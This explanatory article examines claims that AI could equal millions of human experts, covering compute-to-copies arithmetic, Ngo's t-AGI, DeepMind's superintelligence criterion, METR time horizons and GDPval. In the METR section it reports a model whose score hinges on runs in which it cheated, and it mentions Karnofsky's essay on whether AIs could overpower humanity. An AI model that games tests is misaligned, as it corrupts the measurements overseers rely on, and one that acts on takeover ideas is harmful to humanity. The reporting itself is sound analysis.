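# Measuring AI by how many human experts' work it can do at once

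## What does it mean to say that an AI does the work of millions of people?

People who build or forecast advanced AI often describe its scale as a number of workers. They imagine millions of copies of one trained system running at once, each as capable as a human expert and faster. The best-known version of this idea is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware used to train the system could then run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do.

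In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated that definition and gave the country a population. He asks how a national security adviser should view such a country if it appeared in about 2027: "Imagine, say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The word "say" marks the figure as a supposition for a thought experiment. Fortune (2026) described the country as having the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which is a different claim, because 50 million workers who all learned the same things do not know what 50 million different people know.

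Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, had given a larger number in June 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected AI companies to have enough chips by about 2027 to run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents". He was thinking specifically of AI researchers, and compared the 100 million with the few hundred researchers and engineers then at a leading laboratory.

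*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, extends this reasoning further into the future. It estimates that the computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Ten billion copies of a present model could then run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth, though the paper adds that more advanced models may each need far more computing power. AI can already do some of what Amodei's definition requires of a single system. The paper cites an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

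### Models, copies and tokens

Each model behind these claims is a very large file of numbers, together with a program that uses them to continue a text. The program takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In training, the developer feeds the program huge quantities of text and practice tasks and adjusts the numbers until the output improves. This takes months on a large cluster of chips. Running the finished model to produce tokens is called inference. Inference for one user takes far less calculation than training, so the chips that trained a model can then run very many sessions of it. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky made this point before Amodei. Each running session is called a copy, or instance. A copy that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, is called an agent.

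A developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first has to find one or spend years training one, and the second will still know different things. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can also save what a copy of a model has taken in during its work, start more copies from that exact state, and pause and resume them as needed. Aschenbrenner writes that a research laboratory could teach one automated researcher how the lab works and then replicate it, while 100 million new human recruits would each need training.

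The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), applies this idea to companies. Google could have a million AI software engineers with the judgement and unwritten know-how of its best engineers, and a firm could copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign it to a thousand projects. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay is roughly right about how such firms would work. Its claims about copying are the most secure, because a model is a file that can be duplicated.

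Copying the file takes almost no resources, but each copy needs chips to run on. The size of an AI workforce is therefore the available computing power divided by the computing power needed to produce one worker's output. Aschenbrenner estimated this from prices. He assumed tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, each costing about $1 an hour. OpenAI was then charging three cents per thousand tokens for its model GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at the pace of an inner monologue, 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion divided by 6,000 is about 170 million, which he rounded to 200 million people thinking day and night. Reserving half the chips for experiments left the equivalent of 100 million people.

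The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner offered as a rough order of magnitude. If an hour of an expert's thought were worth ten times as many tokens, the 100 million would become 10 million. He also assumed that a model able to do a researcher's job would cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did, because GPT-4 by 2024 cost less than the weaker GPT-3 had at its release. The estimate also counts workers who never stop. A person who works 250 eight-hour days a year works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so 100 million round-the-clock workers would match more than 400 million ordinary employees. Epoch AI, a research group, has since made an estimate for hardware that already exists.

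### Quality, speed and number

Aschenbrenner's division gives a human-equivalent count, which is the number of people whose working output the hardware could match on tasks that AI can do. This can differ from the number of copies running. Twenty million copies at five times human speed and 100 million copies at human speed both come to 100 million human-equivalents, because total output per hour, or throughput, is the number of copies multiplied by the speed of each.

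The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any current thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the gap between people and other animals to explain how a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The guide also compares the three kinds of improvement to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

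Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence correspond to three quantities in the workforce claims: how good each copy is, its serial speed (how fast it gets through steps that must follow one another), and the parallel scale (how many copies work at once). Parallel scale matches collective superintelligence only loosely. A collective superintelligence has to perform well as a whole, so a million copies that never communicate are not one, despite their parallel scale. Its makers can also improve it by organising its members better as well as by adding more of them.

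Separating the quantities shows that the published claims differ more than their headline numbers do. The last column of the table below multiplies speed by number.

| Claim | Quality of each copy | Serial speed | Number | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 10 to 100 times human | Millions | 10 to 100 million for each million copies |
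| Amodei, 2026 | Well above any Nobel Prize winner | Ten actions to a person's one | 50 million | 500 million |
| Aschenbrenner, at first | An expert AI researcher | Already inside the total | Not fixed by the total | 100 million |
| Aschenbrenner, soon after | An expert AI researcher or better | 100 times human | 100 million | 10 billion |

The same phrase, 100 million researchers, therefore stands for a hundred times more work in the last row than in the row above it. Speed is the least precise entry. The 2026 essay repeats the range of 10 to 100, then describes AI as working "hundreds of times faster" than people, and in the same sentence settles on ten AI actions for each human one. Amodei originally based the range only on reading and writing speed. Models in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The definition itself includes the caveat that the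 physical world or other software may slow a copy down.

Speed and number are not interchangeable either. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people find it only a little sooner than one would. A fast worker can more easily replace a group, since it can do the separate parts of a job one after another. The guide's one exception is that a group may have a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single mind lacks.

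Suppose a finance ministry has a million copies of an AI, each as good as a competent analyst and working at human speed. It asks them for credit reports on a million small firms, each of which takes a day to write. The copies finish all the reports in one day, while a single analyst working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years.

Now suppose the ministry wants a million analyst-days of thought to go into a single report on whether the country's banks would survive a deep recession. Some of the work divides easily, because different copies can read different loans. But one bank's losses depend on which others fail first, and the conclusion depends on all the estimates together. If the work has ten stages, each taking a day and needing the results of the one before, two million copies would take ten days, the same as a million. Copies that ran ten times as fast would finish in one day. If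 the answer requires an idea beyond the ability of any of the copies, neither adding copies nor speeding them up can be relied on to produce it.

"A million analysts" can mean a million reports, each as good as one person's, or one report that draws on the thinking of a million people. A developer that shows its model writes a good credit report has evidence for the first meaning. To support the second, it would need evidence of what many copies of the model achieve together.

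Aschenbrenner makes a similar distinction about the systems that might follow the first automated researchers. They would be "quantitatively superhuman", with billions of copies thinking far faster than people. He considers it more important, and harder to imagine, that they would also be qualitatively superhuman. The number of copies does not measure this second kind of superiority. His example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which was novel, creative and beyond the understanding of human players.

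### Why people count in heads

The comparison appeals partly because most readers find the underlying quantities, such as a trillion tokens an hour, hard to picture. Aschenbrenner also described the output as a whole internet's worth of text every day, but his comparison to 100 million researchers makes it clearer what the text might be for. In the 2026 essay, Amodei's image of a country of geniuses helps in a similar way, because a national security adviser already knows to ask what a new country wants, who controls it, and what it could do to its neighbours. The image also implies things that a count of chips does not establish, and Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

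Expressing AI as a headcount also lets forecasters use it in standard economic models of growth and research, which already include the number of workers. For example, the research organisation Forethought studied whether automated AI research would set off a rapid run of software improvements. It first argues that developers could soon run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, then uses a simple model of technological progress to work out what follows.

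The predicted effect of adding millions of AI workers depends at least as much on the model of how labor produces progress as on the number of workers. Aschenbrenner expected about a million times more research effort to make progress only roughly ten times faster, mainly because the researchers would still have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. Amodei illustrates the general point with an air force that has run out of planes, which hiring more pilots would not help. He proposed that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a further unit of intelligence adds when other things are in short supply.

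Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, took up that proposal with a model that estimates those returns. Its results depend on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how strong the bottlenecks are, and how productive AI is at its tasks, which is the only one of the three that resembles a headcount.

The main doubt about the workforce figures is that a headcount leaves out the tasks the copies cannot do, and those tasks may delay the rest of the work however many copies there are. It also leaves out the time the copies must spend waiting, for example for cells to grow or, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues, for the results of one breakthrough before they can start work on the next.

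## How can an AI be compared with a group of experts instead of one?

A human-equivalent count starts from hardware. A more direct method is to give an AI and a group of people the same task and see which does it better. The result depends on how many people are in the group and how much time they have. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, based a definition on those two numbers.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) treats it as a matter of degree. It defines a t-AGI as an AI that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the work. A one-second AGI would be better than people at quick trivia questions and at recognising objects. A one-hour AGI would have to beat experts at exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs,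 such as giving a legal opinion. A one-month AGI would also have to beat them at tasks like founding a startup and writing a new operating system. A one-year AGI would have to be better at basically everything, because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects, even the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. He judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

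The time limit applies only to the experts. The AI may run for any length of time and in any number of copies. Ngo did not limit the number of copies because he expected the hard part to be doing a task at all, and thought that a system able to do it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

Ngo adds a second number, n, to describe performance beyond that of individuals. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. Even when n is one, this standard is stricter than the one for a t-AGI, which has to beat most experts but not the best one. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together on a task for a year.

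A commenter on the post objected that the time limit doesn't count the years of learning behind an expert's answer. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could use intuitions built up over many years to answer in one second some string theory questions that were far beyond any AI of the time. Ngo replied that a fair comparison would set the original research as the task, with the full time allowed for it, rather than questions chosen to suit someone who has already done the research. The same problem arises with groups, because twenty specialists who have one day for a task still bring several hundred years of combined training to it.

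### DeepMind's criterion for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use a smaller group than Ngo but give it more time. They use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a benchmark, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. That is about as many people as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

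Such a group, with 30,000 people, would put in 300,000 years of ordinary employment over ten years. Ngo's group would put in eight billion years of work, but all within one calendar year. It isn't clear which standard is harder to beat, because the smaller group would have time to run an experiment, learn from it and design the next one many times over.

The paper fixes the date of the technology the group can use because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. At the extreme, a group could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no AI could ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. Ngo's definition sets no date, so read literally, it lets the eight billion people use whatever AI they already have.

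Genewein and colleagues considered a second definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because this standard could be much harder to meet, if people can keep using AI to extend their abilities far into the superhuman range. They also thought the name would be misleading, because people would still have to direct a powerful AI towards results they find worthwhile, even if they could add no useful thinking to it.

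A footnote defines the standard in their criterion as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the optimal size. This gives "superintelligence" a fairly definite meaning, but nobody can assemble such a group to test an AI against.

### How a group comparison differs from a headcount

A company might run ten million copies of a translation model, each doing as much work as a professional translator, for a human-equivalent count of ten million. It might then set all the copies to deciphering Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete that nobody can read. If no copy can find a way to begin, a team of 200 linguists and archaeologists with ten years to work on it could easily do better.

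A system might be so large that one copy fills a data centre. It might translate as many pages of contracts a day as fifty translators, which gives it a headcount of fifty for that job. But in one year it might also design a better fusion power plant than 20,000 engineers could in ten. This could be counted as replacing 200,000 engineers, but only for reactor design. Buying more chips raises a headcount, but it improves the result of a group comparison only if the system can use them to produce a better answer.

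The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, applies the same distinction when it decides how long a task is. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of an AI could divide up the problems. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

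### What METR's time horizons measure

METR expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

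P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β equal to one, an agent would complete a third of the tasks that are twice as long as its horizon, and 80% of those a quarter as long. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

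When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By April 2026, the horizon was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of uncertainty from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR was running short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. METR (2026) had enlarged its set in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer, but had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. It regards results above 16 hours on this set as unreliable. Results also depend heavily on scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if the runs in which it cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

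METR added much longer tasks in its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind these figures are mostly estimates. METR also tried a few tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use.

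The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

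A one-week horizon does not make a system a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense, because it means the system completes half of a set of mostly software tasks, while Ngo's definition requires it to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its testers also come to each task as a new hire or freelancer would, without a permanent employee's background. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on tasks the company's own researchers gave to agents in October 2026, the agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on that work was therefore about three hours or less.

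Time horizons also don't measure cooperation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks in its original study involve interacting with other agents, which would probably make the tasks harder. A long horizon is therefore evidence about what one copy can do in place of one person, but not about how a thousand copies would work together or compare with a team.

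### What GDPval measures

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and some take several weeks. Each requires a real piece of work, such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

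In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of its comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%, as CoinGeek reported. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025). The testing firm Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, which uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three are almost level. The ratings do not measure how far any of them is ahead of a professional.

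OpenAI also found that a model combined with expert review can take less time and money than an expert alone. The saving depends heavily on the review. Suppose an expert needs seven hours for a task and one hour to check the model's attempt, and redoes the whole task if the attempt is not good enough. If 47% of attempts are acceptable, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.53 × 7, or 4.7 hours, per task, which is 1.5 times as fast as working alone. If 70.9% are acceptable, the average is about three hours, or 2.3 times as fast. A model that wrote its attempt in a second instead of ten minutes would hardly change either result.

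Beating one professional is also much easier than beating several. Suppose an AI's reports vary in quality exactly as professionals' reports do. The AI would win half its comparisons with a single expert, but it would beat the best of ten experts' reports one time in eleven, since each of the eleven reports is equally likely to be the best. If the AI made ten attempts and someone could pick out the best one, its chances would be even again. These odds apply only if the ten experts work separately. If they divided the task according to what each knew best, they might produce a better report than any of them could alone.

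### Why group baselines are rare

One of METR's experiments comes closer to a group comparison. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, each building on the previous record. In 82 steps, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The total gain was 33-fold, which equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, those gains took the volunteers about 5,600 hours, or nearly three person-years of 250 eight-hour days.

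METR then let six AI models continue separately from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR calculated that one could spend between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, before human work became the better value. METR used the volunteers' record to put a price on human progress, but no team of people started from the same point with the same budget.

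Hiring such a team is expensive. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $6,000 for one person. Fifty people working for four weeks would cost $1.2 million for one attempt at one task. Under DeepMind's criterion, 20,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would cost $60 billion per problem, and the result would arrive long after the AI had become obsolete.

A tester with enough money would still have to decide whom to hire. Beating a badly run team proves little, and nobody knows how close a real team comes to the well-coordinated one in DeepMind's definition. The tester would also have to decide which tools the experts may use. If they may use current AI, the test compares an AI with people who have AI. Banning it may mean testing people who are out of practice at working without it. A group limited to the technology of 2010 would also still have the knowledge its members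 have gained since then.

A fair test would use unpublished problems, since a model may have learned the answers to published ones. The testers would recruit several groups for each problem, so that the result did not depend on how well one team worked together, and would let each group organise itself. Judges would score the answers without knowing where they came from. The testers would report the number of people, their time and their tools, along with the AI's computing power, running time and any human help. They would also give the same problems to single experts and single copies of the AI. If a thousand copies did no better than one, the AI's win over a group would not be due to the number of copies.

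An easier substitute is to test the AI on problems that a whole field has failed to solve. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents settled a long-open question about the Navier–Stokes equations. But nobody recorded how many person-years mathematicians had spent on it, and the agents could build on the mathematicians' published work. DeepMind's criterion also includes the word "reliably", so a test would need to use many problems chosen in advance and count the AI's failures as well as its successes.

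## Why might the hardware that trains a model be enough to run millions of copies?

The number of copies a training cluster can run depends on how much compute it took to train the model relative to the much smaller amount needed to generate each token. The calculation is short, and people disagree about the answer mostly because they make different guesses about how models will grow and how many tokens of AI output match an hour of human thought.

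### Deriving the number

Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and D the number of tokens in its training data. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total. That takes two operations per parameter, or 2N FLOP. In training, the chips also have to work out how to change each parameter to improve the model's prediction, which takes about another 4N. Training therefore costs about 6N per token, or 6ND in total. Producing a token with the finished model costs only the first 2N, so the training budget would pay for

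6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens of output. N cancels out. A model with twice as many parameters costs twice as much per token both to train and to run, so the result depends only on how much text the model learned from.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated how much text GPT-3 could produce with the compute used to train it, as part of a 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and producing a token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so the same compute could produce about 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion in GPT-3's training data. Steinhardt took 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, as the speed of human thought. Someone who thought at that speed day and night would get through about 263 million tokens a year, so 900 billion tokens come to about 3,400 years of thinking.

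The number of copies is the years of thinking divided by the length of the training run, because chips that ran the model as efficiently as they trained it would produce the 3D tokens in the time that training took. GPT-3's training took about 35 days, so the same chips could have run about 35,000 copies at human speed for another 35 days. That is as much output as 3,400 copies would produce in a year. If a model trained on 24 trillion tokens over 100 days, a common length for leading models, the same chips could run a million copies.

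Steinhardt expected a leading model in 2030 to take about 10^28 FLOP to train, 33,000 times as much as GPT-3. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how best to use training compute, developers should increase model size and the amount of data equally. Each would then grow with the square root of compute, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the compute used to train it, so a well-balanced successor would use another four times as much data. From these figures, Steinhardt calculated about 2.5 million years of thinking, then reduced the estimate to 1.8 million, mainly because developers might run short of text. The middle half of the possibilities ranged from 0.4 to 10 million years.

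His central forecast implies about 470 trillion tokens of output and so about 160 trillion training tokens, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3 had. The ends of his range imply about 35 trillion and 880 trillion. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If data and model size share that growth equally, the number of copies that a training cluster can run grows about 2.2-fold a year.

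### From brains to tokens

The argument predates Steinhardt's version and originally relied on the brain instead of on words. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on "biological anchors" that estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky used figures within the report's ranges in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes about whether AIs with merely human abilities could overpower humanity. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The training budget would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so he concluded that the developer could run "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

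Karnofsky chose figures consistent with human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036, and noted that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. Steinhardt thought the estimate somewhat high even for such a large training run. A budget a hundred times larger than the one he forecast for 2030 would, by his square-root rule, give ten times as many years of thinking, or about 18 million.

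Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, applied the argument to GPT-4. He estimated that OpenAI trained it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which means the chips delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At 10^12 FLOP per token, they could produce 3 million tokens a second. He assumed each copy would generate 10 tokens a second, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at once. He then assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the model before, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

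Davidson assumed that larger models would need more computing power per token, while Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms would offset the increase. A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore gives a hundred times as many copies on Aschenbrenner's assumption, compared with ten times as many on Davidson's.

A later estimate, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), also relies on better algorithms, along with chips designed for inference. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or about 50 million human-equivalents.

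### Why the estimates differ so much

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post, compared several of these methods. The table shows its results for a model that a single company trains in 2030. The methods that use words count a person as 10 words a second.

| Method | What it assumes about the cost of running a copy | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of training cost to running cost | Rises in proportion to the whole training budget | 7,800 |
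| Number of chips | Rises with the size of the model, to 100 times GPT-4's | 20 million |
| Comparison with the brain | 10^15 FLOP per second | 22 million |
| Flat cost | Stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The highest result is almost 800,000 times the lowest, although both assume nearly the same amount of training compute. They differ because the methods assume different amounts of computing power per token. In terms of the formula 3D, the fixed-ratio method puts all the extra computing power into a larger N and keeps D at its GPT-3 value. No developer would train a model that way, and the post calls this its least appealing method. The flat-cost method puts all the extra computing power into running more copies.

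Prices since 2020 give the flat-cost assumption some support, at least for single tokens. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price per token of economy models halved about every 1.1 years. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, so the best available model has not become steadily more expensive per token as models improved. But prices include profit margins, and one model may do much more work per token than another.

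The estimate of human thinking speed matters less, but it can still change the answer about tenfold. *Counting AGIs* tried speeds from 1.2 tokens a second, for typing, up to Davidson's. Steinhardt's 380 words a minute measures condensed thought, in which a few words stand for a whole sentence. The same research put fully worded thought at about 4,200 words a minute, which would cut GPT-3's 3,400 years to about 300. Epoch AI found a larger gap when it estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. When it assumed each worker needs the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second, it got about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer than its estimate from tokens.

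### Where the formula needs correcting

The formula treats a FLOP spent on generating text as equal to a FLOP spent on training, but chips are much less efficient at generating text. According to Steinhardt's hardware figures, an Nvidia A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, which is enough arithmetic for about 890 GPT-3 tokens. To produce a single token, however, the chip has to read every parameter from its memory, which it can do only about 12 times a second. (GPT-3 is too large for one A100, but splitting it over several leaves the ratio the same.) One copy running alone would therefore leave almost 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle.

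Training avoids the problem because the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters again for each new token. Operators partly avoid this by serving many copies together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each copy. Even so, *Counting AGIs* uses an estimate that H100 chips reach only about 15% of their theoretical maximum when running GPT-4. If a cluster does useful arithmetic a third as fast when generating as when training, it will produce about D tokens in the time the training run took, instead of 3D.

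Newer hardware is reducing this penalty. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for plain arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula still works if N counts only the active parameters, both in training and in running the model. Mixing total and active parameter counts causes errors. For example, the fixed-ratio method in *Counting AGIs* gives ten times as many copies of GPT-4 if a tenth of its parameters are active for each token.

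Reinforcement learning changes the 6ND figure. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The chips therefore have to generate text before the model can learn from it. Steinhardt considered a similar case in which a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and learns from five of them. For each token it learns from, the model generates 6.4 tokens at 2N each, and the adjustment takes another 4N. The total is 16.8N instead of 6N, so the training compute would be enough to generate 8.4D tokens instead of 3D.

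Reinforcement learning thus increases the number of copies the training hardware can run for a given amount of training text, and a developer who uses it heavily already runs a great many copies during training. In February 2026, it still used less computing power than the initial training on text. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that developers could increase it about tenfold before the two were equal.

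A developer may also have other uses for the cluster. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it odd to assume that a company would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then devote the cluster to running millions of copies of it. A company in a race would want to start training the next model. *Counting AGIs* cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that splitting computing power evenly between training and running models is close to optimal. A company that did this would have about as much computing power for running copies as for training.

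The training cluster is also only part of the hardware that a successful developer could use. Steinhardt guessed that training GPT-4 took about 0.01% of the world's computing resources. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for rented chips, since it could turn them directly into revenue. This seems right for a system that could replace skilled workers. The training cluster would then set a minimum for the number of copies, and the company could add more as fast as it could rent or buy chips.

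### Models that think at length

All these estimates assume that an AI needs about as many tokens for a task as a person does. Since late 2024, most leading models have been reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model needs k tokens for each token of human thought, the number of human-equivalents falls by a factor of k. If k is 1,000, 20 million copies would do the work of only 20,000 people.

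Some early reasoning models were expensive to run at full strength. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) note in *The Price of Progress* that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Du found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models, and they also use more tokens.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the first AI as good as top human experts might be scarce. He started from OpenAI's spending on computing, which was about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour. If that spending tripled each year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. He then supposed that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour. OpenAI could then afford to run about 5,000 such AIs at once. Because they work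 day and night, he counted each as four people, for a total of 20,000 human-equivalents, compared with Aschenbrenner's 100 million.

Nobody knows whether the first expert-level AI will cost ten times as much as a person, and Greenblatt offered the figure only as an illustration. A developer can reach a given ability either by training a better model or by letting a weaker one think for longer. Thinking for longer is the quicker route if it works, but it makes the AI expensive to run. If developers take that route, they will have their first expert-level AI before they can run millions of copies.

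Ord thinks reinforcement learning pushes developers in this direction. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument that this training mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which the developer then has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied that there is little data behind this estimate, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

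Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found more direct evidence that cost is not a growing problem. It compared what AIs and people cost on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. On tasks that each leading model completes half the time, the AI's cost as a share of the human cost had not risen from one model to the next. Even when Redwood capped spending at a thirty-second of what a person would cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. On such tasks, which are mostly software, progress has not depended on paying more than a human wage. Greenblatt's scenario could still come true in harder kinds of research, where the only successful attempts may be very long ones.

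### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

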